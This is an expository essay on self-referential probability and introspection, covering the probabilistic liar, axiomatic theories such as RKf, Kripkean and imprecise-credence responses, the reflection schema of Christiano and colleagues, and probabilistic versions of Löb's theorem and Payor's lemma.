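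## Why can full introspection contradict itself when sentences refer to their own probability?

If sentences can refer to themselves, positive introspection about every sentence contradicts the laws of probability. This is true even for an agent free of the poor eyesight, bias and confusing evidence that can keep agents from knowing their own credences. Such an agent could apparently introspect perfectly, and a partition model describes what its credences would be like, but sentences in that model cannot refer to themselves.

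### Operators and predicates

In the language of a probability frame, "the probability that … is at least r" is an *operator*. Like "not", it attaches to a sentence to form a longer one. Every sentence about a probability is therefore longer than the sentence whose probability it concerns, so no sentence can be about itself, and we can work out where each sentence is true by starting with the shortest ones.

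A *predicate* attaches to a name, so if "has probability at least r" is a predicate, it attaches to names of sentences. Logicians name each sentence with its own code number, which turns a claim about a sentence into a claim about a number.

Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, prefers predicates to operators because operators make it hard to generalise. With operators alone, we cannot say that Annie is certain that Billy is unsure of something, since "something" ranges over sentences. We also cannot state in a single axiom that every logical truth has probability 1.

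Predicates bring self-reference with them, through a result called the *diagonal lemma*. Let F(v) be any formula with one variable, such as "the sentence with code v has probability below 1/2". The lemma provides a sentence δ for which ordinary arithmetic proves

δ ↔ F(the code of δ).

To construct δ, let s(n) be the code of the sentence we get by putting the number n in place of the variable in the formula with code n. Let m be the code of the formula F(s(v)), and let δ be the sentence F(s(m)). Then s(m) is the code of the sentence we get by putting m in place of v in F(s(v)), which is δ.

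Ordinary life can produce the same pattern. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves in which Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice is bad at acting, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will is below 1/2. A politician can also refer to his own credences by accident. Smith says that he has no high credence in anything the next prime minister says today, unaware that he is about to win the office himself.

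### The probabilistic liar

The *probabilistic liar*, π, is a sentence equivalent to "the probability of π is below 1/2". It resembles the ordinary liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", but π leads to a contradiction only when we ask what credence an introspective agent could have in it.

- Suppose P(π) is at least 1/2. By positive introspection, the agent is certain that P(π) is at least 1/2. This is equivalent to not-π, so the agent is certain of not-π and P(π) = 0.
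- Suppose P(π) is below 1/2. By negative introspection, the agent is certain that P(π) is below 1/2. This is equivalent to π, so P(π) = 1.

Each supposition leads to a contradiction. Apart from introspection, the argument uses only two laws: provably equivalent sentences have the same probability, and if not-π has probability 1, π has probability 0. An agent with exact positive introspection also has negative introspection, so exact positive introspection is enough for both cases.

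The argument also works without assuming that the agent is certain about its own credences. Suppose only that when its credence in π is at least 1/2, the agent considers it more likely than not that its credence is at least 1/2, and that when its credence is below 1/2, it considers it more likely than not that its credence is below 1/2. The same two cases rule out even this weaker assumption. Schechter's *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* explains that the philosopher Michael Caie relied on it in 2013.

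A coherent agent cannot be fully introspective about its credence in π. Because π is equivalent to "my credence in π is below 1/2", the agent must have the same credence in both. If its credence in π is 0.4, it has a credence of only 0.4 in the true claim that this credence is below 1/2. If its credence in π is 0.9, it has a credence of 0.9 in the same claim, which is now false.

A model with two worlds, u and v, shows how Alice's credences can be coherent under her boss's policy. She gets the promotion at u but not at v. Her credence in u is 0.4 at u and 0.6 at v. The policy holds at both worlds, so she is certain of it, and her credences obey the laws of probability. But they are coherent only because she doesn't know what they are. At u, her credence in the promotion is 0.4, yet she gives probability 0.6 to its being 0.6.

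### A contradiction from certainty alone

The argument about π requires introspection for credences on both sides of 1/2. In *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) derive a contradiction from a basic theory, which they call RKf, and positive introspection for probability 1 only. "Type-free" means that the probability predicate applies to sentences that contain it.

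RKf includes classical logic, arithmetic and a theory of the rational numbers. Its axioms give each sentence at most one probability, between 0 and 1. A purely mathematical sentence has probability 1 if and only if it is true. The probability of not-φ is 1 minus the probability of φ, a disjunction is at least as probable as either part, and P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) − P(φ and ψ). By a rule called *necessitation*, if the theory proves φ, it also proves P(φ) = 1.

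Suppose we also take positive introspection for probability 1 as an axiom, and let λ be a sentence equivalent to "the probability of λ is not 1".

1. λ ↔ P(λ) ≠ 1, by the diagonal lemma.
2. If P(λ) = 1, then not-λ, by classical logic from step 1.
3. The conditional in step 2 has probability 1, by necessitation.
4. If P(P(λ) = 1) = 1, then P(not-λ) = 1. This follows from step 3, because RKf implies that when a conditional has probability 1, its consequent is at least as probable as its antecedent.
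5. If P(λ) = 1, then P(P(λ) = 1) = 1, by positive introspection.
6. If P(λ) = 1, then P(not-λ) = 1, by steps 4 and 5.
7. P(λ) ≠ 1, because λ and not-λ cannot both have probability 1.
8. λ, by steps 1 and 7.
9. P(λ) = 1, by necessitation. This contradicts step 7.

Step 9 applies necessitation to λ, and the proof of λ used the introspection axiom. The proof therefore assumes both that the agent is introspective about its certainties and that it is certain of whatever follows from this introspection. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that a model of RKf could still satisfy the introspection principle, as long as the principle is not an axiom.

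For example, an agent with credence 0.6 in λ satisfies step 5 trivially, because its credence in λ is not 1. But it cannot be certain that it satisfies step 5. It is certain of the rest of RKf, which together with step 5 implies λ, so its credence in step 5 can be at most 0.6. This escape does not work for π, because the two-case argument assumes nothing about what the agent thinks of its own introspection.

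Other principles fare little better as axioms:

| Principle | Can it be added to RKf as an axiom? |
|---|---|
| An agent certain of φ is certain that it is certain of φ | No |
| An agent not certain of φ is certain that it is not certain of φ | No |
| An agent certain that it is not certain of φ is not certain of φ | No |
| An agent certain that it is certain of φ is certain of φ | Yes |
| Miller's principle | No |

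Of these principles, only converse introspection for probability 1 avoids contradiction. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that it is consistent with RKf by interpreting the theory so that every sentence has probability 0, 1/2 or 1.

Their result about Miller's principle is more surprising, because the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had called the principle uncontroversial. The statement that P(λ) = 1 is equivalent to not-λ. Suppose the agent gives this statement positive probability. Conditional on it, λ is certainly false, but Miller's principle requires λ to have conditional probability 1. So the agent must give the statement probability 0. It must then also give not-λ probability 0, so P(λ) = 1. But by necessitation, the agent must give probability 1 to the statement that P(λ) = 1, which contradicts the probability of 0 derived above.

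Schechter shows that much weaker principles also lead to problems. One requires a rational agent to give probability 0 to "φ, and the rational credence in φ is 0". This follows from Trust, and also from New Reflection if there are only countably many candidates for the rational credence function. Let L be equivalent to "the rational credence in L is 0". Then "L, and the rational credence in L is 0" is equivalent to "L and L", and so to L. By the principle, the rational credence in L is therefore 0, which makes L true. We have proved L, so a rational agent should surely give it some credence, but the principle requires credence 0.

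Allowing a rational agent to be unsure of the principle does not help much. The principle applied to L implies L, so an agent that gives this instance of the principle any positive probability must also give L positive probability. Therefore, an agent that satisfies the principle for L must be certain that it does not satisfy the principle for L.

A common response to the ordinary liar paradox is to revise logic, often by giving up the law that every sentence is either true or not true. Schechter's argument doesn't use this law. The only purely logical principles it relies on concern "and", such as the equivalence of "L and L" with L.

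### Montague's theorem

In 1963 the logician Richard Montague showed that a contradiction like the one about λ arises if necessity is a predicate of sentences. Let μ be equivalent to "μ is not necessary". If μ were necessary, it would be true, and so it would not be necessary. Hence μ is not necessary, which makes μ true. But this argument proves μ from necessary principles, and whatever we can prove from such principles is necessary, so μ is also necessary.

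Montague's argument relies on *factivity*, the principle that what is necessary is true. Cieśliński and colleagues reject the corresponding principle for certainty, because an agent can be certain of something false. Their proof instead uses positive introspection to get from the agent's certainty of λ to certainty of not-λ. Some philosophers hold that only necessary truths should have probability 1. If so, factivity would hold for certainty too, and Montague's argument would apply to probability without introspection.

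Many logicians took Montague's result as a reason to keep necessity as an operator. But truth is normally a predicate, and logicians have responded to the liar paradox by looking for a better theory of truth. Campbell-Moore thinks they should treat probability the same way.

### Keeping self-reference out

One could return to operators, or use a hierarchy of languages in which each language can describe only the probabilities of sentences in the languages below it. Alfred Tarski proposed such a hierarchy for truth. In either case, π is no longer a sentence, so introspection does not lead to a contradiction. But Annie's opinion about Billy becomes difficult or impossible to state. A hierarchy also splits credence into separate notions, although people appear to have just one that applies to everything they can say.

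Restricting the grammar doesn't rule out Alice's case either. "Alice will be promoted" contains no probability predicate, and an operator language can state her boss's policy as an extra assumption. If Alice is introspective and certain of the policy, she faces the same problem as the agent considering π.

Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that Alice should not believe that her boss has this policy. If she did, she would have to consider herself an "anti-expert" about her promotion, someone whose opinion on it tends to be wrong, and they think a rational person never learns this about herself. Campbell-Moore replies that the same advice fails for π, because the equivalence there is a theorem of arithmetic, which an agent could doubt only by doubting arithmetic. If we need another account of π, we might as well use it for Alice and let her believe what she knows about her boss.

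### Dropping introspection

Someone persuaded by Williamson's clock example may be happy to give up introspection. RKf without an introspection axiom is consistent and can be interpreted using the ordinary natural numbers, and Cieśliński and colleagues say that their results fit Williamson's position. The computer scientist Paul Christiano and his co-authors instead weaken introspection so that it covers only open intervals of values.

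But giving up introspection does not solve the problem for probability frames. Campbell-Moore adapts a 1985 theorem by the philosopher Vann McGee. Let γ be equivalent to the statement that not all of these claims are true: the agent is certain of γ, it is certain that it is certain of γ, and so on without end.

Suppose γ is false at some world. Then every item on the list is true there, so the agent is certain of γ. The agent is also certain of every item, because each item after the first is the statement that the agent is certain of the one before. If its probabilities are *countably additive*, meaning that the addition law extends to infinite lists of incompatible possibilities, the agent must also be certain that all the items are true together, which is equivalent to not-γ. But the agent cannot be certain of both γ and not-γ, so γ is true at every world.

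It follows that the agent is certain of γ at every world, and therefore certain at every world that it is certain of γ, and so on without end. But then γ is false. So no countably additive frame with ordinary arithmetic, including any finite one, can interpret the full predicate language. Alice's two worlds can accommodate one troublesome sentence, but not all the sentences that the diagonal lemma provides. Campbell-Moore leaves open whether any frame whose probabilities are not countably additive can interpret the full language.

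Cieśliński and colleagues run into the same problem when they add countable additivity to RKf. The stronger theory is consistent, but for some property it proves that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for each natural number, yet it also proves that some natural number lacks it. They regard this as almost as bad as a contradiction and prefer RKf.

### Letting probabilities be ranges

Campbell-Moore's own solution extends Kripke's 1975 theory of truth. It starts with a frame and assigns truth values to sentences in stages. The first stage settles only sentences that mention neither truth nor probability. Later stages settle claims about the truth and probability of sentences that already have values.

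Suppose an agent gives probability 1/3 to each of three worlds. A sentence ψ is so far true at one world and false at another, and it has no value yet at the third. "P(ψ) is at least 0.3" is true, because ψ has probability at least 1/3. "P(ψ) is at least 0.7" is false, because ψ can have probability at most 2/3. "P(ψ) is at least 0.5" has no value yet, because it depends on whether ψ is true at the third world.

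Eventually the process reaches a stage that adds nothing new. By then, sentences that ultimately depend on ordinary facts have values and exact probabilities. But if the process starts with no values assigned, π never gets one. It can get a value only after its probability is known to lie on one side of 1/2, and that requires π to already have a value at some worlds. We can therefore say only that its probability lies between 0 and 1.

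Introspection now needs a new formulation. In Campbell-Moore's version, if it is *true* that P(φ) is at least r, the agent is certain that it is, and if it is *true* that P(φ) is not at least r, the agent is certain of that. Both principles hold if the underlying frame is introspective. They require nothing in the case of π, because neither "P(π) is at least 1/2" nor its negation counts as true.

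The original positive principle, without the word "true", also holds in these models, but the negative one fails for sentences like π. The same thing happened to Ann when her degrees of belief were not additive. Campbell-Moore does not recommend simply dropping the negative principle, because that would not be a systematic solution.

The main drawback of Kripke's scheme is that it doesn't preserve the laws of probability. It makes "φ or ψ" true only if φ is true or ψ is true, so "π or not-π" also gets the whole range from 0 to 1. An agent of this kind is not certain of "π or not-π", which is one of the simplest truths of classical logic.

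The final model also treats every sentence without a value as not true. The claim that P(π) is at least 1/2 therefore does not hold in the model, but its negation does. In Campbell-Moore's formal language, that negation is equivalent to π. ("Not at least 1/2" means the same as "below 1/2" for exact credences, but not for ranges.) Awkwardly, someone who accepts the model must assert π while denying that π is true.

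Campbell-Moore develops two alternatives that keep more of ordinary probability. One represents an agent's opinion by a set of probability functions. Each function in the set gives "π or not-π" probability 1, so the agent can be certain of it. The other uses ordinary probabilities but keeps revising them. In the simplest case, if π has probability 0 at one stage, it comes out true and has probability 1 at the next, which makes it false again. The probabilities remain classical, but no stage is the right one. (*Logical Induction* (2016) considers similar sentences about a reasoner's credence on a particular day.)

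Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, defends a view close to the first alternative, that a rational agent should suspend judgment about π and that imprecise credences represent this attitude. But we can then construct a new troublesome sentence about suspended judgment itself. Philosophers call this a *revenge* problem. Bowen answers that the agent's attitude to the new sentence should be indeterminate.

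### Giving up coherence

Caie takes the paradox as a reason to doubt that rational credences must obey the laws of probability. One standard argument for those laws is that, for any credences that break them, some credences that obey them are more accurate however things turn out. Caie objects that an agent's credence in π affects whether π is true, so the agent should judge a set of credences only by how accurate it would be if the agent adopted it.

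Suppose the Brier score measures the agent's inaccuracy, and let x be its credence in π and y its credence in not-π. If x is below 1/2, π is true and the total penalty is (1 − x)² + y², which is always more than 1/4. If x is at least 1/2, π is false and the penalty is x² + (1 − y)². The lowest possible penalty is therefore 1/4, at x = 1/2 and y = 1. The lowest penalty for a coherent agent is 1/2, when both credences are 1/2.

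On Caie's criterion, then, the agent should have credence 1/2 in π and credence 1 in not-π, although these add up to 1.5. Being certain of not-π means being certain that its own credence in π is at least 1/2, which is correct. The agent keeps this self-knowledge, but only by violating additivity.

A defender of the standard argument would point out that the coherent credences 1/4 and 3/4 receive a lower penalty than 1/2 and 1 whether π is true (1.125 against 1.25) or false (0.125 against 0.25). But an agent that moved its credence in π to 1/4 would make π true, and its penalty would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. The dispute is about whether the agent should take this effect into account.

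Campbell-Moore argues against Caie's criterion because it has even stranger consequences for other self-referential sentences. It can require negative credences, different credences in logically equivalent sentences, and failures of introspection. Its recommendations also depend on the accuracy measure and can conflict with those of a betting criterion revised in the same way. Campbell-Moore suggests that the agent should instead use its current credences to assess the ones it could adopt. An agent should not use its credences to set prices for bets on π.

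These replies weaken Caie's case for this kind of incoherence, but they do not restore classical probability. Campbell-Moore also gives up the classical laws for sentences like π, as she acknowledges. The advantage of the Kripkean theory is that it replaces them with a definite set of non-classical laws and keeps the classical laws for ordinary sentences.

### Is introspection to blame?

Like full introspection, Miller's principle, factivity and Schechter's very weak principle lead to contradictions, and the last two don't concern whether an agent can tell what its credences are. The paradox is therefore poor evidence for the kind of ignorance that Williamson describes. His clock observer is unsure of an ordinary fact about her evidence, whereas these contradictions come from sentences whose truth depends on the agent's credence in them. A perfectly introspective agent could still be certain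 of its credences about rain, clocks and coins.

Rewording the introspection principles is not enough on its own, though. Adding "it is true that" helps with π only because, in Campbell-Moore's models, some claims about π's probability are neither true nor false. If Alice has an exact credence in π, either it is true that this credence is at least 1/2 or it is true that it is not, and the reworded principles are as demanding as the old ones. She avoids the contradiction by having a range instead of an exact credence.

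On Ramsey's view, her credence that she will be promoted is exact if there is a single price at which she would switch from buying a ticket that pays if she is promoted to selling one. If her credence is exact, she must be incoherent, doubt what she has learned about her boss, or be unable to tell which side of 1/2 her credence is on.

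## How close to full introspection can an agent that reasons about itself come?

An agent like Alice, who cannot tell which side of 1/2 her credence is on, may still know it almost exactly. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that an agent can obey the laws of probability, have a language that describes all its own credences, and still be right about each of them to within any margin above zero, however small.

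The four worked on the problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and came to it from the theory of truth. Tarski had shown that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* presents the result as a loophole, since such a language can contain its own subjective probability function. According to the paper, little is lost by replacing truth with probability, because most meaningful claims need a probability below 1 anyway.

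### The reflection schema

An agent's opinions about its own credences can be wrong even if the agent is coherent. Let P be the function that gives the agent's actual credences, and let Pr be the symbol for P in the agent's own language. A coherent agent could have P(rain) = 0.7 and be certain that Pr(rain) = 0.1.

The *reflection schema* connects them. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

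if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

The schema covers sentences that contain Pr. The numbers a and b may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so the schema also applies to a credence of 1, for example with a = 0.99 and b = 2.

An agent with credence 0.7 in rain is therefore certain that this credence is between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.699999 and 0.700001. It need not be certain that the credence is exactly 0.7, because every interval in the schema contains other numbers. In the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, Christiano calls this a modest limitation and notes that programmers already avoid relying on exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

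The schema has a useful consequence in the other direction:

if P(a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

If P(φ) were below a, the agent would be certain that Pr(φ) was below a, so it would give no probability to Pr(φ) being between a and b. The same argument works if P(φ) is above b. When a and b are the same number r, the result is a strong form of converse introspection. An agent that gives any positive probability to having credence exactly r in φ does have credence r in φ.

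### A credence of one half in the liar

The schema still rules out every credence except exactly 1/2 in the probabilistic liar π, which is equivalent to "Pr(π) < 1/2". As under full introspection, a credence below 1/2 would make the agent certain of π, and one above 1/2 would make it certain of not-π.

At 1/2 there is no contradiction. The agent is certain that its credence in π is between 0.499 and 0.501, and it is certain of every narrower interval around 1/2 as well. None of these intervals settles whether the credence is below 1/2. The agent gives that claim probability 1/2, as it must, since the claim is equivalent to π. (The claim is false, and so is π.)

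If we replace 1/2 with any other value between 0 and 1, the agent's credence is that value. Yudkowsky uses 0.3 as an example. The agent then gives probability 0.3 to its credence being slightly below 0.3, and probability 0.7 to its credence being at least 0.3.

Unlike Campbell-Moore's Kripkean theory, this approach gives π an exact credence and obeys every law of classical probability for every sentence. Campbell-Moore finds the result interesting but prefers her own rewording of introspection in terms of truth.

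### Why such an agent exists

The proof involves finding self-consistent credences, starting with the credence in π. Given a proposed value x, we ask what credence in π an agent could have if it were certain that its credence in π lies in every interval containing x.

| Proposed credence in π | Credences the agent could have in π |
|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 1 |
| Exactly 1/2 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
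| Above 1/2 | 0 |

A proposed credence works if it is among the credences it allows, and only 1/2 meets this condition. If the agent had to be certain of the exact value of x, no proposal would work, because "Pr(π) < 1/2" would be certainly false in the middle row, and that row would then allow only 0.

The full proof treats all sentences at once. Let T be a consistent theory that the agent must be certain of, such as standard set theory.

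1. Take the set of all coherent credence functions that give T probability 1. A mixture of two such functions is another one, so the set is *convex*. It is also *compact*, which here means roughly that limits of functions in the set stay in the set and that every sequence has a part that approaches a limit.
2. For each function P in the set, list every statement "a < Pr(φ) < b" for which P(φ) really is between a and b. Let f(P) be the set of functions that are certain of the whole list.
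3. f(P) always has a member. Take a model of T and interpret Pr as P. Everything on the list is true in this model, so a function that gives 1 to whatever is true there and 0 to the rest belongs to f(P).
4. f(P) is convex, because a mixture of two functions that are certain of the list is certain of it too.
5. Suppose the functions P₁, P₂, … approach P, the functions Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, and each Qₙ is in f(Pₙ). Then Q is in f(P). If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, so is Pₙ(φ) from some point on. From there on Qₙ is certain of "a < Pr(φ) < b", and so Q is certain of it.
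6. By a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces, some P is a member of its own f(P). That P is certain of every interval its own credences fall in, as the schema requires.

Step 5 would fail for exact values. A sequence of credences can approach 1/2 without ever equaling 1/2, so certainty about the exact values in the sequence need not become certainty about the exact value of the limit.

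Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no procedure for finding one, and Yudkowsky stated in his announcement that nobody had shown how to compute these credences. The construction in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* (2015) needs a device that can tell whether any given program will halt, which no computer can do.

The same construction addresses a different gap. In the 2013 proof, Pr is a bare symbol, and T proves nothing about it that could conflict with the agent's actual credences. If a formula defines the credences instead, T might prove something that does conflict with them. The construction prevents this by defining the credences through a search for a proof in T that rules out some finite list of approximate credences. If the search succeeds, the formula assigns credences from that same list, so a consistent T can never rule out any list.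 The agent has accurate opinions about its credences, but it could not have reached them by studying the definition of those credences in T.

### Certain of a falsehood about itself

Let η be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(η) < 1". If the agent's credence in η were below 1, the schema would make it certain that Pr(η) < 1. It would then be certain of η, which contradicts the assumption. So P(η) = 1, which means the agent is wrongly certain that its credence in η is below 1.

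The mistake is as small as a mistake can be, since the agent is also certain that its credence in η is above 0.999999. By contrast, the agent at world a in an earlier example was certain that it had credence 0.9 in a sentence to which it gave credence 0. But the smallness of the mistake creates another problem. It is a theorem of T that any number below 1 falls short of 1 by more than 1/n, for some natural number n. The agent is therefore certain that its credence in η falls short of 1 by more than 1/n for some n, yet for each particular n it is certain that the gap is no larger than 1/n.

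This is the pattern that Cieśliński and colleagues thought almost as bad as a contradiction. It is consistent because some models of T contain *nonstandard* natural numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number. The reciprocal of such a number is above 0 but below every ordinary positive fraction, and the agent's uncertainty about itself is infinitely small in this sense. The nonstandard numbers also put the agent outside the scope of the theorem Campbell-Moore adapted from McGee, which applies only to frames with ordinary arithmetic.

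A decision problem in the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* suggests that infinitely small errors can do harm, because the ratio of two infinitely small numbers can be any size. Let κ be equivalent to "Pr(κ) < 0.1", so that the agent's credence in κ is 0.1 and κ is false. Option A pays 10 if κ is false and nothing if it is true. Option B pays 5. The agent calculates the expected payoff of each option, conditional on choosing it.

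Suppose the agent is certain that it will choose B and believes it gives A an infinitely small probability. The schema fixes its opinion about this probability only to within ordinary fractions, so it leaves open how that probability divides between "A and κ" and "A and not-κ". The agent may therefore think that, if it chooses A, κ is more likely than not. It then expects less than 5 from A and takes B, as it was certain it would, though A would have paid 10. Coherence and the schema together allow such an agent.

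### Why the agent cannot believe the schema

The schema describes the agent from outside. The agent's language also has a sentence that makes the same claim about Pr: for all φ, a and b, if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1. Researchers call this sentence *inner reflection* and the schema *outer reflection*. Ideally, an agent with outer reflection could also be confident of inner reflection.

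If inner reflection is true of an agent and its credences are coherent, the agent must give probability 0 to the claim that both conditions hold. To see why, suppose that inner reflection is true and that Pr obeys the laws of probability. The sentence η is provably equivalent to "Pr(η) < 1". If Pr(η) were below 1, then by inner reflection Pr would give "Pr(η) < 1" the value 1, so Pr(η) would also be 1, which is a contradiction. Hence Pr(η) is 1 and η is false. T proves that not-η follows from the two conditions, so the agent can give their conjunction no more probability than it gives not-η, which is 0.

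An agent with outer reflection can be certain that it is coherent, but such an agent is also certain that inner reflection is false, even though its actual credences have the property that inner reflection describes. The agent at world s in Samet's almost-partition models makes the opposite mistake of being certain that it is introspective when it is not.

The agent also cannot improve with experience, because it assigns probability 0 to its own reflectiveness, and conditioning on what it observes about itself cannot raise a probability of 0. An agent that started with a small positive credence might be able to raise it this way.

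Giving up outer reflection to keep inner reflection is worse. An agent certain of inner reflection and of its own coherence will be certain that Pr(η) = 1, and therefore certain that η is false. Its credence in η will then be 0, even though it is certain that its credence is 1.

Some room for compromise remains. For any margin ε above 0, an agent with outer reflection is certain of each instance of this weaker principle:

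if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a − ε < Pr(φ) < b + ε) > 1 − ε.

To see why, suppose the agent gave a violation nonzero probability. It would then give nonzero probability to Pr(φ) being between a and b, so P(φ) really would be between a and b, inclusive. By the schema, the agent would be certain that Pr(φ) was in the wider interval. By the schema again, it would be certain that its credence in this was above 1 − ε, which leaves no probability for a violation. But an agent can be certain of every instance without being certain of the generalisation, just as it can be certain that such an n exists while rejecting every particular n.

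An agent can more easily believe that it satisfies averaging, meaning that its expected value for each of its credences equals that credence. A fixed-point argument like the one above yields a coherent agent that satisfies averaging and is certain that it does. Because averaging allows overestimates and underestimates to cancel, the proof can mix a function that is confident of averaging with another chosen to correct the first one's errors. Samet's theorems would imply that such an agent has full introspection, but they cover only finite frames.

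### Löb's theorem and trust in one's own reasoning

Yudkowsky and his colleagues wanted probabilistic reflection for a practical reason. An AI system that acts only on what it can prove in some theory T might have to decide whether to build a successor that also acts on proofs in T. It would want to know that these proofs are reliable, so it would want to prove □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ" and φ might be "this action is safe".

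*Löb's theorem* severely limits how far a theory T can prove its own reliability. If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. So T can prove that any proof it has of φ would be correct only if it already proves φ. When φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ is equivalent to the statement that T is consistent, and the theorem becomes Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. T may be able to prove that a weaker theory is reliable, but if each system needed such a proof before trusting its successor, each successor would have to use a weaker theory than the one before it.

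The standard proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
- T proves □φ → □□φ.

The last of these is positive introspection for proof, so we can ask what happens to Löb's theorem when high credence replaces proof and introspection is only approximate.

Suppose an agent is certain of "if my credence in φ is at least 0.9, then φ". A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would imply that the agent is also certain of φ. To imitate the standard proof, let L be a sentence equivalent to "if my credence in L is at least 0.95, then φ". The agent can then reason as follows.

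1. Suppose my credence in L is at least 0.96. Then so is my credence in "if my credence in L is at least 0.95, then φ".
2. By approximate introspection, I am at least 0.99 confident that my credence in L is at least 0.95.
3. By steps 1 and 2, my credence in φ is at least 0.96 + 0.99 − 1, or 0.95.
4. That is more than 0.9, so φ.

The agent is now certain of "if my credence in L is at least 0.96, then φ". If that number were 0.95, the sentence would be L itself. The agent would be certain of L, then certain that its credence in L was at least 0.95, and so certain of φ. The proof fails because of this gap of 0.01, which comes from step 2. With exact positive introspection, a credence of at least 0.95 would make the agent certain that its credence was at least 0.95, and the proof would succeed. Approximate introspection lets us shrink the gap to any positive number, but not to 0.

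The probabilistic version of Löb's theorem is false. An agent that satisfies the reflection schema has credence 0 in "0 = 1", so it is certain that this credence is below 0.9. It is therefore certain of "if my credence in '0 = 1' is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", since a conditional with a false first part is true. If the theorem held, the agent would also be certain that 0 = 1, which contradicts its credence of 0.

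So this agent can be certain that it does not believe contradictions, whereas a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. This is a real gain, but it falls well short of general self-trust. Suppose the agent's credence in rain is 0.95, and it is certain that this credence is at least 0.9. If it were also certain of "if my credence in rain is at least 0.9, it will rain", it would be certain of rain, which it is not. The agent therefore cannot be certain of the corresponding conditional for any sentence whose credence lies between 0.9 and 1. That seems right, since something believed to degree 0.95 may well be false, but it means the agent can trust its own credences only to a degree. In 2013, Yudkowsky did not regard the original obstacle as overcome. He wanted a version that a machine could compute and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

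### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem is useful as well as obstructive, so something is lost when it fails for probabilities. Suppose two programs are playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Let x be "both programs cooperate", and let each program cooperate if it finds a proof of x. Then □x → x is provable. By Löb's theorem x is provable too, so the programs find the proof and cooperate. This argument no longer works if credence replaces proof.

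*Payor's lemma* supports the same kind of cooperation. The lemma is that if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x. Its proof doesn't use □φ → □□φ, the property of provability that caused the problem above.

In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, Abram Demski adapts Payor's Lemma to credences. Bx means that the credence in x is above a threshold c, which is strictly between 0 and 1. Demski assumes two rules. If the theory proves φ, it proves that φ has probability 1. If it proves φ → ψ, it proves that ψ is at least as probable as φ. Under these rules, if the theory proves B(Bx → x) → x, it also proves x.

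1. x → (Bx → x), by logic alone.
2. Bx → B(Bx → x), because by step 1 "Bx → x" is at least as probable as x.
3. B(Bx → x) → x, by assumption.
4. Bx → x, by steps 2 and 3.
5. B(Bx → x), because the theory has just proved "Bx → x", which therefore has probability 1.
6. x, by steps 3 and 5.

The argument also avoids the uncertainty that usually accumulates in a chain of inferences. If φ and φ → ψ each have probability above 0.9, we can conclude only that ψ has probability above 0.8. In general, a threshold of c drops to 2c − 1. Step 2 doesn't lower the threshold, because x entails "Bx → x".

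Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, applies the lemma to a group. Three agents have thresholds of, say, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Let E be "all three cooperate", and let BE mean that the credence in E is above 0.9, the highest threshold. Each agent cooperates if the credence in "BE → E" is above its own threshold, so all three cooperate if that credence is above 0.9. This conditional is the assumption that Payor's lemma needs, so E follows. The derivation uses a single credence function for the whole group, so it only covers agents that agree about these sentences.

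A commenter on Kumar's post considered less reliable agents. Suppose that when the conditions are met, we can show only that the credence in each agent's cooperation is above 0.9. Then the credence that all three cooperate is above 0.7, and the lemma establishes only this, not E. Demski replied that this result is less informative about what the agents will actually do. We should expect them to cooperate only if their probability estimates are good.

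### Are the rules safe?

Demski was unsure of the assumptions. His two rules are trivially consistent, since one could give every sentence probability 1, even contradictions. To rule this out, he suggested adding two more: refutable sentences have probability 0, and P(φ) + P(ψ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∨ ψ). He left open whether all four rules are consistent in a language that contains sentences like π.

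The four are consistent together, because the consistent theory RKf includes them all. There is also a direct argument, which starts with ordinary arithmetic and any coherent credences. Each later stage gives credence 1 to every sentence that was true at the previous stage and 0 to the rest. Any sentence whose proof uses the rules n times is true from stage n onwards. No contradiction is true at any stage, so the rules cannot prove one. No sensible agent has credences like these, but they are enough to show consistency.

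The rules imply a kind of exact introspection. If the theory *proves* that the credence in φ is 0.7, it also proves that the agent is certain of this. Demski notes that this resembles a principle Christiano and his co-authors had to reject. Their principle applied to every credence the agent has, whereas this one applies only to credences the theory can prove. The theory never proves which side of 1/2 the credence in π is on, so the liar argument does not apply.

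Kumar tried to show in another way that the rules are consistent, by deriving them within the logic of Christiano and his co-authors. The derivation assumes that the agent is certain of exactly the sentences T proves. Demski objected that this assumption is false, because the agent is certain of η, which is neither provable nor true. Kumar has since added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused", while standing by some of its core intuitions.

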